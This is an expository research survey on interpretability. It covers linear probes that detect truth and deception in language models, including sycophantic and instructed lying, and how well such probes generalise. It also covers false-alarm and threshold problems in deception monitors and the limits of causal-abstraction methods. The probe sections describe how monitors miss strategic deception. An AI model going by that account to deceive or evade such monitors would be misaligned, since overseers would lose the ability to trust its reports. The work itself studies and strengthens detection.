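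*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to other symmetries. Musical chords, for instance, have a symmetry under transposition and inversion, and the theory uses it to derive the circle of fifths found in learned chord embeddings.

On this account, a circle reflects regularities in the text and may have nothing to do with how the model calculates. That fits the finding that Llama-3.1-8B represents months in a circle but adds in base 10. It could also explain why different models converge, since they learn from similar text. *Convergent Evolution* reports periodic number codes across very different architectures, including in models not trained specifically on numerical tasks.

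Neither explanation accounts for the whole pattern. Lee and colleagues point out that the existing proofs apply to the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear features in the middle of the network, and nobody has explained why. How often a pairing appears in the training data also seems to matter. In two language models, researchers found a linear map from a country's activation to its capital's, a pairing that is common in text. They found no such map for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had reported the same contrast, even where the model had learned both relations well.

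## Probes for truth and deception

Researchers would like to tell from a language model's activations whether it is stating something false, and whether it is doing so deliberately, because the text alone often reveals neither. The probes are ordinary classifiers, usually linear. Most of the difficulties come from the labels, because truth and deception are harder to label than the properties studied in most probing experiments, such as whether "ran" is a verb.

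### True statements, contrast pairs and instructed lies

The simplest method is to train a probe on statements the researcher already knows to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published a widely used collection of such statements in 2023, on subjects including the locations of cities, translations from Spanish and comparisons of numbers.

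A contrast pair presents the same statement twice, once followed by "True" and once by "False". Collin Burns and colleagues used such pairs to look for a truth direction without any labels. They searched for a probe whose output p, a number between 0 and 1, satisfies

p(statement + "True") + p(statement + "False") = 1

and whose two values are far apart. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, combined the two methods. They took a model's own answers to trivia questions, added "True" or "False" to each, and trained a probe to predict whether the added word was right.

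| Model's answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| right | "True" | 1 |
| right | "False" | 0 |
| wrong | "True" | 0 |
| wrong | "False" | 1 |

With equal numbers of all four, neither the answer alone nor the added word alone predicts the label.

Deception probes usually get their training labels from an instruction given to the model. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe, which other researchers introduced in 2025. A prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The researchers then insert the same factual statement as the model's reply to both prompts, and train a probe to tell which prompt came before it. They leave out the last five tokens of the reply, so the probe has to detect the effect of the instruction. For example, it may receive the activations for "The blue whale is the" but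 not for the word that makes the statement true or false.

### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

These probes often score close to 1 on data like their training data but can fail on other data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five types of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four but failed on two kinds of lying. In sycophantic lying, the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In what Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted lying, the user has asked for dishonest statements, so a true statement counts as the lie.

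Probes for instructed lying perform just as unevenly. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on two new datasets. Most probes did very well on AI Liar, where, as in the training data, honest and deceptive examples contain identical replies and differ only in the prompt. The best score was far lower on Roleplaying, where the replies differ.

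| Study | Training data | AUROC on similar data | AUROC on new kinds of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues | answers to TriviaQA questions | 0.69–0.76 | 0.68–0.74 (HaluEval), 0.57–0.68 (PopQA) |
| Ying and colleagues | one type of true and false statement | above 0.95 | about 0.55 (sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying) |
| *Probing and Steering* | instructed lying | up to 1.000 | up to 0.992 (AI Liar), up to 0.706 (Roleplaying) |
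| Natarajan and colleagues | instructed lying | not comparable | 0.689 (mean of ten deception datasets) |

Bhandari and colleagues report the lowest scores on similar data, but they used models with only 2 to 3 billion parameters and a harder task, which was to judge answers the models had written themselves. Model size may also matter for detecting deception, as an earlier probe on Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.964 on Roleplaying.

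When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of each of the ten datasets in the last row and tested it on the rest, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of them, so the datasets are not intrinsically hard to separate. Finding training data that works for all ten is harder. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different prompts, statements, layers and selections of tokens. The wording of the honest and deceptive prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer for only 2.7%.

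They also wrote prompts for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and built probes from them. Choosing the best of these probes for each dataset raised the average score from 0.689 to 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because they chose each probe by its score on the test data. The best single probe, which they chose on separate examples, averaged 0.721. The largest gain was on questions from MASK, a benchmark in which the prompt gives the model a reason to contradict its answers elsewhere. The standard probe scored 0.374 there, worse than guessing, and a probe built from prompts about lying under pressure scored 0.697.

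### What a truth label leaves open

A probe trained on true and false statements might track truth, what most people would say, or a surface cue such as whether two names often occur together.

| Statement | True | Commonly believed | Names often occur together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | yes | no |
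| Sydney is the capital of Australia | no | yes | yes |

If a dataset contains only statements like those in the first two rows, the last three columns are identical. A probe that tracks any one of them perfectly will be 100% accurate, so we can't tell from its accuracy which one it tracks. Neither more examples of the same kind nor the earlier selectivity test, which measures how easily a probe memorises random labels, will help. Negated statements like the one in the third row distinguish truth from the cue, but only common misconceptions distinguish it from popular belief.

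Some probes fail on negated statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that were nearly perfect on simple factual statements from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements, meaning they ranked false ones above true ones almost every time. This would happen if they had learned whether the names in a statement belong together. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement. Whether a statement is true depends on whether the names belong together and whether there is a "not", and combining these is the XOR problem from the toy network. The early layers may not have combined them yet.

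In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how much a surface cue could explain by training classifiers on the wording of Marks and Tegmark's statements, without using a language model. These classifiers were close to chance on most datasets but 97–99% accurate on statements comparing the size of two numbers. A probe's success on those comparisons alone is therefore little evidence that it has found a representation of truth.

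Moving between datasets is more revealing. A wording classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the cues that indicate truth in one set indicate falsehood in the other. The published truth probe for Llama-2-13B did almost as badly, with 7% accuracy, and the one for Llama-2-70B was near chance at 55%. But after training on both kinds of comparison, the probes for both models were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, where the wording classifier managed only 49%. Garg expresses such a result as the share of the available room above the classifier that the probe fills:

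(probe's score - wording score) / (1 - wording score) = (0.97 - 0.49) / (1 - 0.49) = 0.94

Training a probe on statements where a cue and the truth disagree can stop it from relying on that cue, but researchers can only do this for cues they have thought of. A probe that transfers from number comparisons to Spanish translations could still be tracking popular belief rather than truth, since most people who know Spanish would give the right translation.

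A probe trained without labels can also track a property other than truth. The consistency condition for contrast pairs holds for any yes-or-no property that reverses when "False" replaces "True", such as whether most people would agree with the statement.

The balanced labels of Bhandari and colleagues also don't fully prevent a probe from relying on answer length. Suppose 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long ones are wrong. Answer length alone doesn't predict whether the added word is right, but length and the word together do. A probe that outputs 1 for a short answer with "True" or a long answer with "False", and 0 otherwise, is right 70% of the time. A linear probe can't combine the two features by itself, but Bhandari and colleagues mainly used a probe with three hidden layers, which can.

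This also complicates their comparison of probes. The best linear probe scored 0.61 to 0.71 on TriviaQA, and the multilayer probe scored 0.05 to 0.10 higher. They conclude that a single direction misses some of the information about correctness. But the label depends on whether the answer's correctness matches the added word, which is XOR with the labels reversed. Even if correctness itself lay along a direction, a linear probe could fail because the model had not computed whether the two matched.

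The results on new datasets are still encouraging. Probes trained on the balanced labels beat those trained on ordinary right-or-wrong labels in five of six comparisons, by up to 0.11, although ordinary labels did better on TriviaQA for two of the three models. One would expect this pattern if ordinary labels let a probe exploit peculiarities of TriviaQA. But the two kinds of probe also use activations from different tokens, which may explain part of the difference.

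Ying and colleagues' expectation-inverted lies separate literal truth from what the listener expects. Because true statements count as lies in these cases, a probe that tracked literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked honesty towards the listener would have an AUROC near 1. The probes scored about 0.55, which suggests that they tracked neither consistently.

### When the model is mistaken

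So far "truth" has meant truth according to the researcher, but a study of what a model represents also has to allow for the model's mistakes. In *Operationalizing Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Harding proposed three conditions for an activation to represent a property. The activation must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the property. The first coordinate of the toy network meets the last condition. When we copied a = 1 into a run whose input had a = 0, the activation misrepresented the input, and the network gave the answer that would have been right for a = 1.

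A truth probe that detects a model's beliefs should reproduce the model's mistakes. Suppose a model outputs that Sydney is the capital of Australia however the question is phrased. The probe should then label that statement "true", even though the researcher's label is "false". A probe that outputs "false" matches the researcher's label but must be detecting something other than the belief the model acts on, such as uncertainty or a competing association with Canberra. Perfect accuracy on facts the model gets wrong would therefore be evidence that the probe does not detect the model's beliefs. A test set containing only facts the model gets right cannot distinguish between these probes.

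Some deception datasets label lies by comparing a model's answers with each other, so the label doesn't depend on which answer is correct. For their sycophancy data, Ying and colleagues first asked each question without any context. They then asked again, adding that the user had, for example, a PhD in mathematics and preferred another answer, and labelled the new reply a lie if the model switched. This assumes that the first answer was the model's settled belief and that the switch was insincere. A model might also switch because it treats an expert's opinion as evidence, in which case the reply would not be a lie.

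Harding's own test is to intervene on the activation. If an activation misrepresents a property and the model uses that activation, then correcting it without changing other information should improve the output.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts similar conditions on information and use but argues against including misrepresentation, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains a system's behaviour by itself. Under either definition, experimenters need cases of error, because those are the cases in which a model's belief differs from the facts.

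### When a probe beats the model's answer

Sometimes a probe recovers the right answer from a model that has just given the wrong one. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) studied prompts that contained several names paired with tasks, then distracting text, then a question about one name's task. When gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answered wrongly, a probe found the right task 73% of the time. One possible interpretation is that the model has information that its answer does not reflect.

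Part of the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's comes from testing only on questions the model got wrong, where the model's accuracy is necessarily zero. On a yes-or-no question, a probe that disagrees with a wrong answer is right, so random guessing would be right on half of these questions on average. A fair comparison must also include questions that the model got right and the probe got wrong.

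The word "says" is also ambiguous, since it can mean all the scores a language model gives to possible next tokens or only the token with the highest score. Ravulapalli and Chadha construct a model with two classes, 0 and 1, in which the final activation equals the correct class Z and the scores for the two classes are 0 and Z - 2. The model always chooses class 0, even though its score for class 1 depends on which class is correct.

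| Correct class | Final activation | Score for class 0 | Score for class 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | -2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | -1 | 0 |

This model always answers 0, but a probe on its activation identifies the correct class every time, including when the model is wrong. The model's score for class 1 also identifies the correct class, because it is -1 when the class is 1 and -2 when it is 0. The scores therefore contain everything the probe found, and that information is lost only when the model outputs the class with the larger score.

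The same can be true of a real model's complete list of scores, because an output matrix of full rank, as in Lee and Kondor's theorem, preserves all the information in the final activation. A short list of scores contains less information. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much less by asking three vision-language models whether a particular object was in an image. Linear probes on the residual stream recovered nearly everything about the scene. The top two scores, for "Yes" and "No", mainly revealed things that affected the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image. Longer lists also revealed details that weren't in the question, such as the object's size and material, and to some extent facts about other objects. In some cases the top scores revealed as much as a compressed readout of the whole residual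 stream.

A better test of whether the model "knows more" would therefore compare a probe on the activations with an equally good decoder of the scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with Pythia-1.4B, comparing the final activation with the scores for 25 candidate tasks and testing on new prompt wording. They found no detectable difference on the fully trained model's 193 errors. The average log loss differed by 0.007 in favour of the scores, with a 95% interval from -0.179 to 0.162.

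This is weak evidence that the scores contain everything the activations do, because both decoders did badly. The decoder using activations identified the right task for 14% of the errors and the one using scores for 18%, while guessing among the six tasks in the prompt would give about 17%. The decoders had only 20 training examples per task. The result does show that a large gap between a probe and the chosen answer needn't mean the activations contain something the scores lack.

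Correcting the activations gives more direct evidence about the errors. On another set of 271 errors by the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed an activation away from the model's wrong answer and towards the one the probe had decoded. This repaired 174 of the errors, while a random push of the same size repaired 21. Over all 400 trials, including those the model originally got right, accuracy rose from 32% to 75%. So the activations held usable information that the model's answer did not reflect. This comes close to Harding's test, but Ravulapalli and Chadha didn't check that the push left other information unchanged. They also caution that its success does not show that the unmodified model uses the same direction.

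### When prediction is enough

Under certain conditions, someone who only wants to flag suspicious replies for review may not need to know whether the model uses what the probe detects. If high probe scores reliably accompany deception, the monitor works even if the probe detects a by-product of deception rather than a cause. Proof that the model uses a direction wouldn't make the monitor reliable if other kinds of lying don't involve that direction.

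The test data must contain the kinds of deception that will occur where the monitor is used, with labels for what matters. Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends judging methods by their success on practical tasks, but warns in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that a lie detector could excel on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions and still miss strategic deception. Natarajan and colleagues recommend deciding which kind of deception is the main threat and building the probe to detect it. The test data must also contain representative innocent inputs, since earlier probes for instructed lying often flagged fiction and role-play.

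A monitor also needs a threshold that works across all of its inputs, which AUROC on separate datasets doesn't test. Suppose honest replies score 1 and deceptive ones 2 on one dataset, while on another they score 3 and 4. The AUROC is 1 on each dataset, but no single threshold separates honest from deceptive replies across both. If the four groups of replies are the same size, the AUROC on the combined data is 0.75, because the deceptive replies that score 2 rank below the honest ones that score 3.

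False alarms are a bigger problem when deception is rare. If 10 replies in 10,000 are deceptive, and a monitor catches 90% of them while flagging 1% of honest replies, it will flag 9 deceptive replies and about 100 honest ones, so only about 8% of its alarms will be correct. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much work it takes to review an alarm and how much harm a missed lie would do.

The probe should also provide information that a simpler monitor reading only the text would miss. Garg examined published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations with 94–98% accuracy. A classifier using only the words of the conversations was 92–98% accurate. The conversations were synthetic and written to reveal these attributes, so the result doesn't show that the probes would be redundant for real users, but it isn't a reason to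 prefer them either.

A probe needs to be tested again whenever the model changes. Ying and colleagues compared Llama models before and after they were trained as chat assistants. Probes trained on four types of true and false statement detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the original 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.62 in the chat version. Lee and Kondor have moved safety monitors from one model to another without new labels, but the privacy example showed that such a transfer can lose much of what a probe detects.

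Finally, the argument applies to reading a direction but not to steering with it. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on all their datasets together worked on every one, including the two kinds of lying on which the other probes had failed. That may be enough for monitoring, but it doesn't show that the model has a single representation of truth. Suppose true and false statements about geography were at 1 and -1 on one axis, and those about arithmetic were at 1 and -1 on another, with the unused axis at zero. The direction (1, 1) would then separate true from false in both subjects, even if no part of the model ever used it.

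When Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones rose slightly, by an average of 0.05 in log probability. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. They suggest that the general direction may be such a mixture, useful for detecting falsehoods but not for making the model more truthful.

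## Testing whether a network follows a proposed algorithm

A successful patch shows that an activation affects the output, but not which computation the activation is part of. To test a whole computation, researchers write it as a small algorithm and check whether changes inside the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm. If they always do, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

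### Swapping values in both systems

The test works like this:

1. Write the algorithm as a causal graph, with arrows running from the inputs through some intermediate variables to the output.
2. Match each intermediate variable to a part of the network, such as a group of neurons.
3. Pick a source input and a target input. Run the algorithm on the target, but give one variable the value it has on the source, and record the output.
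4. Make the same swap in the network by patching the matched activations from the source run into the target run.
5. Compare the two outputs, and repeat for many pairs of inputs.

The interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is

IIA = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output) / (all swaps tested).

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the test with a network that computes "p and q" for two bits. The proposed algorithm copies p into a variable V1 and q into a variable V2, and outputs 1 if both are 1. The network has two hidden neurons,

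H1 = 0.94p - 0.34q

H2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

and outputs 1 if H1 + H2 is above 1.8. It is right on all four inputs. Suppose we match V1 to H1 and swap from the source (1, 1) into the target (0, 1). The algorithm now outputs 1, because both variables are 1. In the network, H1 becomes 0.60 and H2 stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network outputs 0, and the match fails.

This is the only failure among the 16 possible pairs of source and target, so the IIA is 94%. That score is less impressive than it sounds, because in 12 of the 16 pairs the swap doesn't change the algorithm's output. Matching V1 to a neuron that did nothing would therefore score 75%. On the four pairs where the output should change, H1 gets three right.

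### Searching for a rotation

The match fails because the network stores p and q along directions that don't line up with its neurons. If we rotate (H1, H2) back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly p and q. Swapping the first coordinate and then undoing the rotation gives an IIA of 100%.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds such rotations by training. It multiplies an activation h by a rotation matrix R, replaces some coordinates of the result with the source's, and multiplies by the inverse of R to undo the rotation. Gradient descent adjusts R so that the network's output after a swap matches the algorithm's as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. In the original method, the researcher chooses how many coordinates each variable gets. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a later version that learns the number.

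The main test was a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects w, x, y and z, each a random vector, and the answer is "true" if the two pairs (w, x) and (y, z) are both equal or both unequal. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network that solved the task perfectly, then compared three algorithms that would also solve it. These are the IIAs for a network with 16 neurons per layer:

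| Intermediate variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether w = x, and whether y = z | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| whether w = x | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| the object w | 52% | 53% | 51% |

Chance is about 50%. Without a rotation, a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 60% for the two equalities in layer 1, and the unrotated match closest to the learned rotation reached 73%, so the rotation matters a lot. Geiger and colleagues also searched the subspace for "w = x" for a smaller one that encoded w, and got an IIA of 51%. The first layer appears to hold the relation between the objects and not just the objects. The scores are somewhat generous because they are the best of three runs and come from the data used to train the rotation.

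That last check mattered in their second experiment, on a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". An algorithm with one variable for negation and another for whether the first word implies the second had an IIA of 100% in layer 9. But the subspace for the word-implication variable split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an IIA of 97–98%. BERT may therefore have stored only the two words there. The first layer of the toy network from the earlier sections has the same ambiguity, since swapping both a and b in that layer also swaps a XOR b.

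Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks, whose answers were no better than chance. DAS could not raise the IIA when the hidden layers were small, but it could when they were orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because there were many more random directions to search.

### With no restriction on the map

A rotation is one kind of alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses activations so that parts of them can be matched to an algorithm's variables. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction says that the map has to be a rotation, or even linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets these conditions:

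- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- Every output is reachable from every layer, meaning that some activation there would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task.

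The conditions are fairly mild. One is that different inputs give different activations, which Pimentel and colleagues' information argument about probes also relied on. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, this is almost certain in a randomly initialised transformer. Reachability can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every token in their vocabulary.

Intuitively, the result holds because the map itself can carry out the algorithm's computation. Each activation identifies its input, so a complicated enough map can calculate any variable from the activation and put its value in a separate coordinate. Since every output is reachable, we can define the inverse map so that, after a swap, it returns an activation that produces the output we want.

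The toy network shows how this happens. Its first layer is h = (a, b, c), its output is a XOR b, and it never uses c. Consider an algorithm that does use c:

Z = a XOR c

output = Z XOR b XOR c

The two occurrences of c cancel, so the algorithm always gives the right answer. We can use the function that turns (a, b, c) into (a XOR c, b, c) as the alignment map, and match Z to the first coordinate of its output.

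| | h | After the map |
|---|---|---|
| Source | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Target | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Target after the swap | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The swap changes the network's output from 1 to 0, as it does in the algorithm. The two outputs match for all 64 pairs of inputs, so the IIA is 100%. Yet the source and target in the table differ only in c, which has no effect on the network. The alignment map combined a with c, and the network received only a new value of a. Checking for unnatural activations would not help either, because every swap produces an activation that some input also produces.

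An existence proof doesn't establish that such a map can be found in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained small invertible neural networks to serve as maps. On hierarchical equality, these maps gave nearly perfect IIA in all three layers for both of the algorithms based on equalities. The drop after layer 1 that Geiger and colleagues found therefore depended on their use of rotations. The most complex maps still exceeded 80% IIA on an untrained network.

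The other task was name completion, as in the earlier example with Mary and John. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. These untrained models can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the right names after a swap did not come from anything they had learned.

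As the model trained, simpler maps could reach a high IIA. The 410-million-parameter model began to get the names right at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA before, during and after that point. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA only as training went on. A linear map came close to that only in the fully trained model, and its IIA followed a similar path to the model's accuracy.

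Sutter and colleagues find the linear map intuitively more trustworthy but say they can't justify this formally. Its IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that it too had learned some of the task. Flexible probes raised the same problem. Causal abstraction adds an intervention, but it doesn't settle how much of the task the researcher's own trained function should be allowed to perform.

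### Directions that create an effect

Even a single direction, with no curved map involved, can make an unused input look used. Take the direction w = (1, 0, 1)/√2 in the first layer of the toy network, which mixes a with c. Swapping the coordinate along w gives

h' = target + (w·source - w·target) w.

With the source (0, 1, 1) and the target (0, 1, 0), w·source is 1/√2 and w·target is 0, so h' = (0.5, 1, 0.5). The next layer then has u1 = 1.5 and u2 = 0.5, and the output falls from 1 to 0.5. The two inputs differ only in c. Swapping c alone would not change the output, nor would swapping a alone, because a is 0 in both inputs. Swapping along the mixed direction changes the output because it adds half the difference in c to a.

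Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They construct it by combining a disconnected direction, which differs between the two inputs but doesn't affect the output, with a dormant direction, which could change the output but doesn't differ between the inputs.

Makelov and colleagues found a case in GPT-2 small's name-completion task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two name positions to ignore, and the name mover heads in later layers use this signal to copy the right name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, and earlier work had found that it contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the position signal in this MLP, and another in the residual stream just after the layer. They then measured how much a swap along each direction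 reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference on average, and a larger one reverses it.

| What they swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | -8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, swapping one direction had a large effect, but swapping all 3,072 numbers slightly helped the model. Removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore also eliminated most of the effect. At least 2,304 of the MLP's dimensions have no effect on its output. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they could still find such a direction, and swapping it had an even stronger effect.

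The direction in the residual stream passes the same tests. Everything that reaches the later layers at this token position goes through the residual stream, so no signal can bypass the swap. The direction also closely resembles the one that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to. DAS seems to have found the direction the model uses here.

Makelov and colleagues found similar illusions for facts. Swapping an MLP activation along one direction could make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but swapping the whole activation had a negligible effect. They connect this to a known puzzle in model editing, where altering a layer can often change a fact that the model doesn't seem to store there.

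In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

Makelov and colleagues' own toy example gives the first objection some support. A number x enters a hidden layer as (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The third unit seems to carry the signal, while the first is disconnected and the second is dormant. Yet swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output exactly as swapping the third unit does. But we could rotate this hidden layer, and its weights to match, so that one neuron lies along (1, 1, 0)/√2. This neuron would hold x/√2 and have an output weight of √2, so it would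 carry the whole signal. Of the other two neurons, one could vary without affecting the output and the other could always be zero. The network computes the same function either way, so which direction is the illusion depends on the coordinates.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the same trick in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of the residual stream. I find the reply persuasive only where the separation between components gives some reason to treat the coordinates as meaningful.

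### Parasite features

The same problem can arise with directions that the model does use, but for something else. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. The model is given an extra neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so its behaviour stays the same. Researchers then patch from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, along a direction halfway between the new neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number. This can push the verb towards the plural, as if the model followed a rule that women take plural verbs.

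A parasite feature combines two directions that the model itself does not connect. The discriminating direction separates the inputs into two classes, and the steering direction changes the output in the intended way. Unlike in Makelov and colleagues' illusions, the discriminating direction may affect other outputs, and the steering direction may be active in normal use.

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always link two such directions if the classes are far enough apart and each forms a tight enough cluster. The clusters must be tight because a swap between two inputs of the same class must not change the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. Unlike a rotation, a general linear map can amplify a difference. In the toy network, the rotated direction wrote only half of the difference in c into a. With the coordinates (c, a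 - c, b), copying the first coordinate from (0, 1, 1) into (0, 1, 0) gives (1, 1, 1), and the output falls all the way to 0.

The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Each intervention rotated the activation, applied an invertible linear map to two of its coordinates, and swapped one of the two. In Pythia-1B, such a map let the subject's gender control the verb's number on held-out sentences. Rotations alone had a weaker effect. A rule linking gender to verb number is implausible as an explanation of the model, which makes it a good test of the method.

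The second case is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. To add 27 and 64, one might add 7 and 4, carry the one, and add it to the tens. If the network does this, swapping in the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. Earlier work failed to find a carry variable in it using rotations, but the more flexible map succeeded.

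Sutter and colleagues give two reasons to think that this was a parasite. They moved activations to points across the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. The real inputs formed two groups, with and without a carry, but both groups lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. Changing the answer by 10 required moving the activation at right angles to the line between the groups. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural inputs each lay in the region that produced the matching verb.

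They also ablated the plane, which lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Accuracy averaged 99.12% after they ablated random planes. Sutter and colleagues note that a backup mechanism could in principle hide the damage. Another experiment makes that explanation less plausible, because the same difference between carry and no carry could be made to change the answer by amounts other than 10. These results don't rule out a carry variable in another format, perhaps a nonlinear one.

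### What the safeguards catch

The most obvious safeguard is to restrict the map, for example to rotations. A rotation cannot perform the XOR that let an irrelevant bit into the toy algorithm, or amplify a weak signal. But it can still produce the illusion in GPT-2's MLP, and it can miss real structure, such as the scaled codes in Csordás and colleagues' smallest recurrent networks. Failing to find a matching rotation is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't follow the algorithm.

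In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) work out which maps between representations preserve a correct match. If each variable corresponds to its own block of coordinates, every such match survives when each block is re-expressed separately, in any invertible way, and the coordinates are then rearranged. Any other map breaks at least one possible match. The map that replaced a with a XOR c does not qualify, because it mixes two blocks. After that change, setting the original a to 0 means copying c into the new first coordinate instead of setting one coordinate to a fixed value. The theorem helps carry a match from one representation to another, but researchers must already know the right blocks.

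A control experiment can show how well a particular kind of map could score by itself. If the map also reaches 100% on an untrained model, then 100% on the trained model is weak evidence that the trained model follows the algorithm. Testing an untrained model would probably not expose parasite features, since they rely on directions that training creates. Testing a deliberately absurd algorithm, such as the one linking gender to verb number, seems a better control for those features.

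Testing on new data is also necessary. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) scores DAS on held-out interventions, so a rotation cannot score well just by memorising its training pairs. The result can also depend on how much the new data differ from the training data. In the experiments on random Pythia models, the maps worked on new sentences, but in an additional test on name completion, a learned map failed when the training and test sets had no names in common. Generalisation is good evidence against memorisation, but it does not rule out a spurious pathway. Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction with new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and the illusion persisted.

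Checking for unnatural activations has similar limits. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless departures from normal activations, which only affect directions the network doesn't use, from pernicious ones, which activate normally inactive pathways. A parasite feature can activate such a pathway even when other inputs also produce the resulting activation, as in the swap that produced (1, 1, 1).

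When the IIA is well above chance but far from perfect, it helps to find out which inputs cause the failures. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) call two inputs interchangeable if swaps in both directions give the output the algorithm predicts. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are interchangeable, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

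Li and colleagues first tried this on GPT-2 small, which they had trained to compute "(p and q) or r" from three conditions. They deliberately proposed an overly simple algorithm, with a single variable for the final answer, and found a place in layer 7 where its IIA was about 78%. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "p and q" was true. This is what we would expect if that place held only r. A swap would then combine the source's r with the target's "p and q", and since each condition was true half the time, the IIA would be about 81%. By splitting the variable and repeating the procedure, they recovered the whole formula and could tell it apart from "(p or r) and (q or r)", which always gives the same answer.

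One test gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed ten people with the drinks they poured, then asked about one of them. The proposed algorithm finds the right entry by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs were interchangeable, but the failures were concentrated in the middle of the list. The algorithm worked well for the first three entries and the last one.

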